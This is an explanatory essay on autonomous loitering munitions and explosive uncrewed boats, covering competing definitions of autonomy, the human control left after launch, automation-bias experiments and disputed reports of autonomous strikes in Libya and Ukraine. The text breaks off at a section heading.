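# Autonomous loitering munitions and explosive uncrewed boats: human oversight, risk and responsibility

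## What are loitering munitions and explosive uncrewed boats, and when do they count as autonomous?

A loitering munition is an expendable flying weapon that can wait over an area before it strikes a target by crashing into it. Armies first wanted it for targets that appear only briefly, such as an air-defence radar whose crew switches it on for a minute and then moves. An explosive uncrewed boat is a similar weapon at sea, a surface craft full of explosive that its users expect to lose in the attack. Some writers call it a one-way attack boat.

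Loitering munitions and explosive uncrewed boats are no longer rare. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites research that found manufacturers of loitering munitions in up to 24 states. Ukraine has used explosive boats against Russian warships in the Black Sea since October 2022. In most cases a person still steers the weapon or approves its strike, but some designs can select a target after launch. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Much of the legal and moral argument about these weapons concerns when they meet that definition and what follows if they do.

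### Between the missile and the mine

Missiles and loitering munitions both destroy themselves when they attack. But a missile usually flies fast towards a target that someone chose before launch, and it has little ability to wait. Some cruise missiles can circle for a while, so the distinction is not sharp. A reusable armed drone can wait far longer, up to a day for the American Predator, but it releases separate weapons and flies home. A loitering munition is itself the weapon, so its users lose it each time it works and want it to be cheap. They can recover a few designs if no target turns up.

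The press uses "kamikaze drone" for both loitering munitions and simpler one-way attack drones. The basic Iranian Shahed-136, for example, is a one-way attack drone that flies to coordinates entered before take-off, without waiting or searching for a target. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Much of what people know as drone warfare therefore involves drones closer to slow, cheap missiles than to weapons that search for targets.

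Among naval weapons, explosive uncrewed boats most resemble torpedoes and mines. A torpedo propels itself underwater towards a ship and explodes, while a mine stays in place or drifts until a ship comes to it. An explosive boat moves and strikes like a torpedo, but its users could also leave it waiting in a shipping lane like a mine. *From technology to law*, an article on the legal status of sea drones, makes both comparisons but rejects one with missiles, arguing that a missile is a single-use munition on a fixed trajectory. That distinction may be fair for drones in general, but it is weak for a boat built to make one attack, since the boat is also single-use and many missiles correct their course.

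"Sea drone" is the broader term, which also covers patrol craft and boats that fire at aircraft or ships and return. The 2025 *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, in the passage quoted in the article, describes one-way boats as "remotely controlled, explosive-laden, expendable". The boats that Russia and Ukraine have used so far are remotely controlled, but a later model could do without remote control and still be a one-way weapon.

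### A parked truck, struck three ways

Suppose an army truck is parked beside a barn at the edge of a village, and a unit several kilometres away wants to destroy the truck with a loitering munition.

A human operator flies a piloted weapon by remote link. Using the weapon's camera, she searches for a target, such as a truck, decides whether it belongs to the enemy and steers the weapon into it. She often has a team, and CSIS puts the crew for one such strike in Ukraine at three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. If a civilian comes into view, the operator can steer away as long as the link holds.

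If the operator's weapon has terminal guidance, it can steer itself in the last stretch of flight. She finds the truck and marks it on her screen, and the weapon then tracks what she marked and steers itself in, perhaps even after jamming has cut the link. She has looked at that truck and chosen it, but her judgement is some seconds old by the time of impact, and the weapon may lose the truck and lock on to something beside it.

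Finally, suppose nobody has seen the truck. A commander sends out the weapon with software instructions to attack military trucks in a given area. It circles until its sensors detect something that matches, then dives. The commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the period of time, but the weapon's software determines which truck it attacks, and exactly where and when. If the vehicle by the barn is a grain merchant's lorry of similar build, the weapon may strike it without anyone having decided to attack that lorry.

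A strike is autonomous only if the weapon, rather than a person, selects the target. Headlines often report terminal guidance as autonomy, an easy mistake because the two look the same from outside. In both cases an uncrewed aircraft dives on a truck with nobody at the controls, but with terminal guidance a person has already chosen that truck. The same distinction applies to boats. An operator can steer one into a hull, or mark a ship and let the boat run in by itself. The attack is autonomous only if a commander sends the boat into an area of sea to attack whatever matches a warship.

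Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not, most often because the machine proposes a target and a person approves it. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most existing loitering munitions as working this way, with an operator who must authorise a strike on a target the system has designated, monitors the weapon over a two-way link, and can call it off. A person formally makes the choice, but it is unclear how much they decide by confirming a machine's suggestion, and Bode and Watts worry that sensor-based targeting can make human control "more nominal than meaningful". A single design may also offer several modes, so a crew can steer the weapon on one mission and let it search alone on another. "Autonomous" therefore describes how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself.

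*From technology to law* sets out the shorthand military writers use for these differences. With a human in the loop, the weapon depends on an operator's decisions. With a human on the loop, it acts without those decisions, but a person watches and can veto its actions. With a human off the loop, it acts unsupervised. An operator who steers the weapon into the truck is in the loop, and so is one who marks the truck and then lets the weapon steer itself. If the weapon picks the truck itself, the human is on the loop if someone can stop it in time, and off the loop otherwise.

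The phrase "in the loop" is useful but imprecise. It covers both a pilot who has watched a truck for ten minutes and a clerk who pressed a button because the software put a box around it. The Pentagon's current rules do not use the phrase "human in the loop", although people often suppose they do. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version never used the phrase either, and did not require a human in the loop.

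### "Drone", "AI-guided" and "autonomous"

"Drone", "unmanned" and "uncrewed" mean only that no one is aboard. Such a craft is not necessarily autonomous, since a distant operator may control it entirely. Conversely, *From technology to law* observes that a ship could make its own operational decisions while people on board look after other things.

"AI-guided" refers to a technique, such as using software trained on images to keep a weapon on course without satellite navigation, outline possible vehicles on the operator's screen, or track a truck that the operator has marked. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine. None of these functions makes a weapon autonomous as long as a person picks the target.

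Autonomy does not require AI in the modern sense. The standard example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries produced from the late 1980s for attacks on air defences. Its users launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles, and when its receiver picks up the right kind of radar signal, it dives on the source. No operator chooses the radar. The Harpy's logic is simple, and it needs neither a trained neural network nor a picture of the ground. It still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, and many analysts class it as one. Bode and Watts note that it is less clear whether any force has used it in that mode.

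The radar signal is the Harpy's target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack. Every autonomous weapon has one. A profile may be a signal, a heat pattern, the noise of a ship's engines or a shape in an image, and it is always a stand-in for what the commander wants to hit. A radar signal is a better stand-in than the shape of an army truck seen from above, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar but many civilian vehicles look like army trucks.

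The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, would have taken roughly that step. The US Air Force and Army began studying it with Lockheed Martin in 1998. They planned a small munition that could search about 86 square kilometres for up to half an hour, scanning vehicles with a laser and comparing their three-dimensional shapes with those in its memory. It would then attack the match that ranked highest on a priority list. The programme cost about $150 million before it was cancelled. LOCAAS would have made the third strike on the truck possible, and its designers conceived it well before the current wave of machine learning.

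Bode and Watts examined a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions and, as of 2023, found references to AI in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Three years later, the share must be higher. Still, the finding suggests that autonomy in weapons predates chatbots.

Setting the bar for autonomy very high also causes confusion. CSIS asserts that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia, with a drone called the V2U, has come closest. Yet it says elsewhere in the same paper that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Part of the problem is that the paper's ideal is technically demanding. The machine must take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and decide how to strike it. In the legal debate, an autonomous weapon need only select and attack targets, which a forty-year-old munition that homes in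 on radars can do.

### Older weapons at sea

Navies have a longer history of using weapons with no one aboard. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) traces this history back to fireships, which crews filled with gunpowder, set alight and left to drift into an enemy formation. No one could control a fireship once it was released, but it was not autonomous in any useful sense because it did not select its targets.

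Torpedoes followed in the mid-nineteenth century, though the word was used loosely at first. When W.B. Cushing of the US Navy sank the Confederate ship *Albemarle* in 1864, he used a torpedo that was an explosive charge on the end of a pole, which he carried to the hull by boat. With self-propelled torpedoes, a sailor no longer had to take the charge to the target. With automatic contact mines, nobody chose which ship to sink either, since any hull that bumped one would set it off. Unrestricted use of these mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 led states to agree on limits in 1907.

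A contact mine has a very crude target profile. Modern mines have better ones, and the Turkish Malaman is reportedly designed to identify and classify ships before it detonates. An explosive boat that searched for its own target would combine that kind of trigger with a torpedo's ability to travel. Nasu and Letts see the legal difficulty in a single machine that can both navigate and detonate itself.

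### Two definitions and a weapon that divides them

International forums have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on American policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that the meaning is also unsettled in the American debate. Two definitions are used most often.

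One definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war. Its 2021 position defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses nearly the same words. The ICRC explains that after a person launches the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the strike when it matches a general target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will apply force.

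The other comes from the US Department of Defense, whose *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the omission, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference. In June 2026 the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders an update of the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change.

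The two definitions give the same answer for the Harpy. They also agree that a strike is not autonomous when an operator steers the weapon into the truck. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons includes "operator-supervised" ones, whose strikes a human supervisor can veto, if they can select and engage targets without further input.

They differ over a class of weapon that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, which is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. This matches the difference between marking the truck and sending a weapon out to look for trucks. But the Pentagon also includes "fire and forget" munitions that lock on to a target only after launch, provided the crew uses tactics and procedures to make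 it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are the ones the operator selected.

Suppose a crew sees a column of tanks on a road and fires a seeker-guided munition at that location. Some minutes later the seeker switches on, and the munition strikes the first thing that fits its profile of a tank. The Pentagon would class the weapon as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the column and the procedures were sound. Someone working from the ICRC's text could well call it autonomous, because no one chose the individual tank and a sensor reading triggered the strike. If the column had driven on and another vehicle of similar shape had taken its place, the munition would have attacked that vehicle instead. One could reply that the crew did choose a target and knew the time and place of the strike fairly closely. That is a good argument for a missile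 that flies for one minute, but it weakens with every minute between the crew's last look and the seeker switching on, and loitering munitions are designed to lengthen that interval.

The American categories, as the Congressional Research Service explains, depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. For lock-on-after-launch weapons, that role includes the operator's intentions and procedures, so two identical munitions could be classified differently because their crews used them differently. The ICRC's definition depends instead on what triggers the force, which makes it harder to satisfy by good procedure alone. It is also broader. A mine that explodes when its sensors detect a ship fits the ICRC's wording, but the American directive excludes mines altogether.

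A weapon that counts as autonomous under either definition is not necessarily unlawful, and a piloted weapon can be used to commit a war crime.

### The three rules of war

In 2019, states discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Their expert group concluded that any use of such weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Nasu and Letts quote the three requirements the group named: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

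Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, so the army truck is a lawful target and the grain merchant's lorry, in ordinary use, is not. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, so whether an attack is lawful can depend on who is in the barn. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it proves unlawful, for instance because the supposed army truck is the merchant's lorry.

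## What can a person still decide or stop once the weapon is launched?

Someone can call off an attack only if they can see that it is going wrong, have time to act and can still send the weapon a command. The operator of a piloted weapon usually meets these conditions until the last few seconds. The commander of an autonomous weapon may meet none of them after launch, and so must decide almost everything beforehand. Those decisions apply to a type of target, such as army trucks, rather than to a particular truck and its surroundings.

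### One attack, step by step

The Harop, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, carries a camera and a two-way data link. It flies by itself to a holding area, where the operator picks a target from the video and orders the attack. Bode and Watts describe four points at which the operator can control the weapon: setting the area, redirecting the weapon in flight, inspecting the target before authorising a strike, and aborting if the situation on the ground changes. According to the manufacturer, the same weapon can attack again after an abort.

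The radar-seeking Harpy has no camera, and in autonomous mode it needs no further input from its user after launch. It can break off an attack and resume circling if the radar stops transmitting, but only because it has lost its target. It would continue the attack if a family car pulled up beside a radar that was still transmitting.

The table compares a pilot who has a working video link with a commander who has launched an autonomous weapon that has no link at all.

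| Step | Pilot with a video link | Commander of an autonomous weapon with no link |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Gets approval to attack a particular truck, or to look for one | Approves a target profile, an area and a time limit without knowing which object the weapon will strike |
| Launch | Can still change the destination afterwards | Has the last certain chance to hold back |
| Search | Sees what the camera sees and can look again from another side | Sees nothing from the weapon, which searches within the limits set |
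| Identify | Judges whether this is an army truck, from its markings, the people near it and where it came from | Cannot correct a false match between the sensor readings and the profile |
| Select | Chooses this truck, another one or none | Has left the choice to rules fixed before launch |
| Strike | Can steer away until too little time remains | Cannot stop it, and depends on any fail-safe the designers built in |
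| Assess | Has video up to the impact, but needs another camera to see the damage | Needs another drone or a patrol to learn what the weapon hit, or whether it struck at all |

Many weapons fall between the two columns. An operator using terminal guidance has as much control as a pilot until she marks the truck, but if the link then drops, she can do no more than the commander. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon with a link can still see what is happening and veto the attack. A veto gives less control than choosing the target, because the attack goes ahead by default. If the supervisor falls asleep, the weapon still attacks, whereas a Harop whose operator falls asleep before choosing a target does not.

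### Deciding in advance

The commander of an autonomous weapon can still restrict it to air-defence radars, confine it to one hillside, limit its search to ten minutes, and pick a night when the road below is closed. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope behind this approach, which is that people will spend more of their time on higher-level choices, such as how to comply with the laws of war, and leave technical and tactical minutiae to the system. Leaving the choice of flight path to the system seems reasonable, but whether a vehicle is an army truck or a grain merchant's lorry also looks like a tactical detail, and the lawfulness of the strike depends on it.

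Decisions made before launch become less reliable the longer the weapon searches. Suppose twelve lorries that resemble army trucks pass through a village every hour. A weapon that searches for ten minutes will encounter about two of them, while one that searches for nine hours, the endurance advertised for the Harpy, will encounter 108. The longer search gives the software far more chances to make a mistake, and by the end the commander's knowledge of who is in the village is nine hours old.

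Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, conclude that people's involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. Users need to be able to make judgements about the specific attack. The case for relying on control before launch is weakest when civilians could enter the area afterwards, because a commander who plans for an empty hillside cannot foresee that a family will decide to walk there.

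They allow an exception for autonomous weapons aimed at objects, which might need no live supervision in some narrow circumstances if limits on the weapon and its surroundings make the user certain enough that civilians are safe. For weapons aimed at people, they think supervision or direct control is likely to be necessary every time, because a soldier can surrender or a civilian can join the fighting at any moment.

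### The SIPRI and ICRC control measures

Boulanin and colleagues sort the controls into limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings, and human supervision. They expect users to combine these differently depending on the weapon, where it is used and who operates it. Their report discusses the sea only in general terms, but the same considerations apply to an explosive boat.

Users or designers can restrict what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and with what effect. They can also add fail-safes that make it stop, destroy itself or return to a set place if it malfunctions or strays. Narrowing a loitering munition's target profile helps much less when the targets are trucks than when they are radars. Boulanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about vehicles that both soldiers and civilians use, unless the user can reliably keep the civilian ones out of the area. Programmers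 can also enter a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, but this does not protect a civilian truck that arrives after launch.

A boat sent against warships has a better target type, because warships are military by nature and few in number. But its view is worse, because its camera is only a metre or two above the water, where the horizon is close and waves get in the way. A warship seen bow-on at dusk may not look very different from a coastal freighter. Fail-safes are also harder to design for a boat. A munition that reaches its time limit can crash into an empty field, but a boat that cuts its engine drifts with the current, still full of explosive.

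**Control over the surroundings** means that the user tries to make sure there are no civilians for the weapon to hit by mistake. On land, this can involve fences, warning signs or announcements, which armies already use around anti-vehicle mines. These measures do little when a loitering munition is used against a truck beside a barn in a village, because the weapon covers too much ground to fence off and people live there. They could work over an empty stretch of desert.

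At sea, a navy can declare an exclusion zone and tell civilian ships to stay out. Boulanin and colleagues speak of "declaring and enforcing" such a zone. Enforcement matters because a fishing crew with a broken radio will not hear the warning. The explosive boat can leave the zone if its navigation fails, so the measure also depends on a limit on the weapon. Clearing an area, on land or at sea, does not relieve the attackers of their legal duties towards anyone who turns up in it.

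Under **human supervision**, someone watches the weapon and can veto a strike or take over. Boulanin and colleagues argue that this works only if the supervisor is constantly aware of the situation and has enough time to intervene. The communications link must carry raw sensor data so that the supervisor can see the target itself rather than a symbol on a map. A small munition flying a few kilometres from its crew can often send this data directly. An explosive boat may travel far beyond the horizon, where it has to send the data through a satellite or a relay aircraft.

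Avoiding a wrongful strike on the truck beside the barn depends almost entirely on supervision, because the target type is ambiguous and many civilians are nearby. Supervision is also the only one of these controls that an enemy can disable by jamming.

### When the link fails

When the link drops, the operator loses the live picture, so she cannot see a farmer walk out of a barn. She also cannot abort the attack, even if a colleague watching through another drone warns her. Depending on its design, the weapon might crash, fly to a set place, or continue towards the last target she marked. An autonomous weapon with no link continues its search.

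A slow link can be nearly as bad. Boulanin and colleagues say the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose a munition's final dive lasts ten seconds. The operator needs three seconds to notice a child and press the abort button, the link adds one second, and the weapon needs two to pull clear. She can save the child only if he appears in the first four seconds of the dive. If the link adds five seconds, she cannot save a child who appears during the dive, even though the weapon has an abort function.

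An operator has more time to stop an explosive boat than a loitering munition. At 40 knots, a boat takes more than a minute and a half to cover its last two kilometres, which is long enough for the operator to reconsider if she can still see the ship and send commands to the boat.

When the attackers lose the link, they also lose their record of the strike. The weapon destroys itself and any data stored on board, so the best evidence is usually the video it sent back before impact. Without that video, investigators may have the launch order and the settings, which show what the commander intended but not what the sensors matched. This gap matters for deciding who is to blame. It also matters for the next mission, because a crew that never learns it hit the wrong lorry has no reason to change its settings.

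Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. Bode and Watts quote the head of AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, who expected greater autonomy to "minimize" the effect of electronic countermeasures on the company's weapons. Armies will therefore be most tempted to let a weapon choose its own targets where jamming would prevent an operator from stopping it.

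### What manufacturers promise

Bode and Watts's catalogue of 24 loitering munitions is a useful guide to how many designs offer an abort function or require human approval, though the sample is not random. They chose eight Israeli and four American weapons because companies in those countries had led the field, and added weapons from newer producers such as Turkey, China, Russia and Poland. They made sure to include some that had seen combat, and kept a few that never entered service, such as the British Fire Shadow. They left out weapons made or adapted by armed groups, and Iranian designs such as the Shahed-136, partly because there was too little data.

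The researchers gathered public information on each weapon, starting where possible with material from manufacturers and defence ministries, then using the trade press, other catalogues and social media. Most of the 24 weapons were described as requiring human approval, and most as having an abort option. All appeared to have at least some automated navigation, and at least eight appeared to have some form of target recognition software. The researchers concluded that manufacturers widely accept direct human control in principle, but that the weapons appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without it. If so, human control depends on a setting and an order, both of which an army can change.

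The sample of 24 dates from 2023 and gives a cancelled British project the same weight as a weapon that Russia fires in large numbers. What is true of most of the 24 may therefore not be true of most loitering munitions in use.

Marketing language is a bigger problem. Elbit Systems advertised its SkyStriker as "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, said it strikes "operator-designated targets", which would make it semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Manufacturers also have reasons to overstate autonomy, which impresses buyers, or to understate it, because it alarms diplomats. In 2018 the Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having both autonomous and manual modes. After a UN report on Libya drew worldwide attention to the weapon in 2021, the company stressed that a human operator carried out every strike. Bode and Watts think STM changed its description of the weapon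 but probably not the weapon itself.

Even an accurate manufacturer's brochure describes only what a crew could do with the weapon. Bode and Watts could not learn from open sources what rules crews follow in battle or how carefully they look before they confirm. Their study is good evidence of what manufacturers thought it acceptable to promise in 2023, but much weaker evidence of how much control anyone exercised.

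### When approval is only nominal

Boulanin and colleagues adapt a scale of four ways a person can take part in choosing a target. The user may weigh up each target before starting any attack, choose from a list the machine provides, approve a target the machine has chosen, or only have the option to veto it. They argue that if someone chooses from the list or approves the machine's choice without real thought, the weapon is effectively an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

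How much judgement an operator's approval adds depends partly on what she could have known apart from the machine's suggestion. If she sees only a grainy heat image with a box around a warm rectangle, she has no independent grounds for calling it an army truck. Her approval then delays the strike and records who authorised it, but adds very little judgement. It adds more judgement if she has watched the truck arrive and seen soldiers climb out.

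An operator may also never see the alternatives. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. When an institution rewards speed above all, the workflow can discard options before the commander knows they exist. A loitering munition's software, for example, might show the operator only its best match and omit four similar lorries parked down the road that would have made her doubt the match.

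An operator who expects to be questioned about the decision later also has a reason to press "confirm" rather than refuse. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, points out that a commander who trusts their own intuition and gets it wrong may look negligent, while one who followed an AI recommendation can argue that they used the most advanced tool available.

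Supervising several weapons at once makes all this harder. The Polish company WB Group has claimed that one operator can "effectively control" up to ten of its Warmate munitions at the same time. Boulanin and colleagues cite a very different rule of thumb from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

The number of people needed, N<sub>h</sub>, is the number of vehicles, N<sub>v</sub>, plus the number of payloads on them, N<sub>p</sub>, plus one safety officer. By this formula, one munition with one payload needs three people, the low end of the three to six that CSIS counts for a strike in Ukraine. Ten such munitions need 21. The formula is only a guide, and better software may reduce the number. Even so, the gap between 21 people and one is so large that a single operator of ten munitions is probably not examining ten targets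 with any care.

People are poor at supervising a machine that nearly always works, and poor at taking over suddenly when it fails. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which can fire automatically, twice attacked friendly aircraft. John Hawley, a US Army specialist on how people work with machines, recalls the commander asking afterwards how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Drawing on such cases, Boulanin and colleagues suggest that it may be preferable to keep people in direct control of targeting, because they do better when actively searching than when monitoring. The exception is where a human would be too slow, as in shooting down incoming missiles.

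### Do people trust the machine too readily?

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. The experimental evidence is more mixed than the legal and policy debate suggests, where people worry mostly about automation bias and often assume it occurs.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from features such as its tail shape. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, after which they could change their answer. The adviser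 was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those who knew a little, and 16% for those who knew the most. It was three or four percentage points higher in the harder rounds, when people had less time or could see less of the aircraft. These differences are modest, and the main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows who defers to a machine without showing whether they were wrong to do so.

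In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When the AI gave a false identification, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the civilians in 18.2%. Military training may explain the difference, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

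Kahn and colleagues found that both groups failed to follow correct advice in roughly 45% of trials, and treat this as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to change anything. They counted 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine.

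An experiment on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel also points away from automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested their responses to a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, but more detailed information removed the difference. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. In separate experiments reported by the Australian Army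 Research Centre, AI advice had no detectable effect on people's decisions.

We therefore can't assume that a soldier will approve whatever the software proposes, but none of these results shows that an operator will catch a loitering munition's mistakes. People who approve fewer strikes when a machine recommends them may still miss the bad recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn's participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the operator of a munition that draws a box around a truck sees the machine's answer first and may never form a view of her own. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, an operator might overlook a child beside the truck because the software marks only vehicles.

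Better software may not prevent errors of this kind. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of them with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Commanders can also build too much trust in a system into their orders. Early press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets in Gaza, described operators who had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, training operators to be more sceptical would not have changed much, because their commanders had already decided how much doubt to tolerate.

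## How much have these weapons decided for themselves in war?

People outside the unit that launched a weapon can rarely tell whether a person or software chose its target. A piloted munition and an autonomous one can look alike in flight and leave similar wreckage. To show that a weapon selected a target by itself, investigators must show that its software could select targets, that the crew had switched that function on, and that nobody was steering the weapon or approving its strike. They must also show that the software's selection led to the hit, since the weapon may have flown to coordinates its crew entered before launch, or crashed on the way.

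Each of these points needs different evidence. If the wreck has no antenna, probably nobody was steering the weapon by radio. If the software survives, experts can work out what it could recognise. But only the launch settings or flight data can show which function was running and what it matched, and the explosion usually destroys any data stored on board. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that a weapon with little or no data link may leave investigators no operator's log and no video, which also makes a violation easier to deny. The people who launched the weapon could supply some of the missing information, but they may have reasons to exaggerate what it did or to keep quiet.

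### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of autonomous killing comes from Libya. In March 2020 the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, launched a counter-offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had been trying to take the capital for nearly a year. A panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya for the UN Security Council published its account of the fighting in March 2021. The report is more than 500 pages long but has only a few sentences on the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors, which interested the panel mainly because its delivery broke the embargo.

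The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

In May 2021 *New Scientist* picked up the passage and reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time. Some other outlets left out the "might". The panel had not written that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. It did not describe a particular attack in which the weapon picked its own target, or explain how it knew what the crews had programmed. Because the panel wrote "or", its sentence would still be true if piloted drones had carried out every strike on the convoys. "Remotely engaged" is also an odd description of a weapon that has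 no link to its operator.

The panel had good grounds for placing the Kargu-2 in Libya, but finding a munition there does not show which mode its crew had used. The statement about programming may have come from 2018 advertising by the manufacturer, STM. STM later insisted that people controlled every strike, but its denial is not much better evidence than its advertising, since it was selling the weapon. The Libyan government's side probably had a munition that had been advertised as able to attack by itself, but nobody has shown that it did so in Libya.

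### Why jamming favours automatic guidance

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, most of it about terminal guidance, mainly because of jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone usually depends on two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone and one carrying commands to it. A jammer drowns these signals in noise, most effectively at the end of the flight.

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a pilot transmits from ten kilometres away and a jammer of equal power sits on the truck she wants to hit, a drone 100 metres from the truck is about a hundred times closer to the jammer than to her. It therefore receives the jammer's signal about 10,000 times more strongly. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. She may have a clear picture for most of the flight and lose it just before impact. If the drone can hold its course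 towards the truck she has marked, the jamming matters much less.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10 or 20% to 70 or 80%. The estimate is rough, but even a much smaller improvement would give both armies a strong reason to adopt the technology. A second reason is to protect pilots, who have become prime targets themselves, as Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* for the *New York Times*. Automation reduces the time pilots are exposed by requiring less of their attention, and removes that exposure if the drone needs no pilot.

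By January 2026 both sides had drones that could sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the newspaper's reporting, also describes automation of the final stage and links Ukraine's adoption of these drones to their resistance to jamming. Until the summer of 2026, armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target after an operator had chosen it, according to *NYT* (2026) by the Russian exile outlet Meduza.

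Jamming explains terminal guidance better than it explains autonomous target selection. If the pilot has already seen the truck and marked it, the weapon doesn't need to select a target. Autonomous selection helps an army when the link is likely to fail before anyone has seen a target, or when the army wants to launch more drones than it has pilots to fly. Both armies also defeat jamming without autonomy by flying some drones on a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them. Radio noise can't interfere with the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits where a drone can go, but its wide use suggests that armies turn to automation partly for convenience and partly out of necessity.

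Press reports often blur these distinctions. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position at night and coordinated the timing of their strike themselves. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* repeats the account. Software that times an attack does something a pilot used to do. But the drones could have coordinated the timing whether a person or a machine had chosen the position, so the timing is not evidence of autonomous target selection.

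### Ukraine's "Terminator" test

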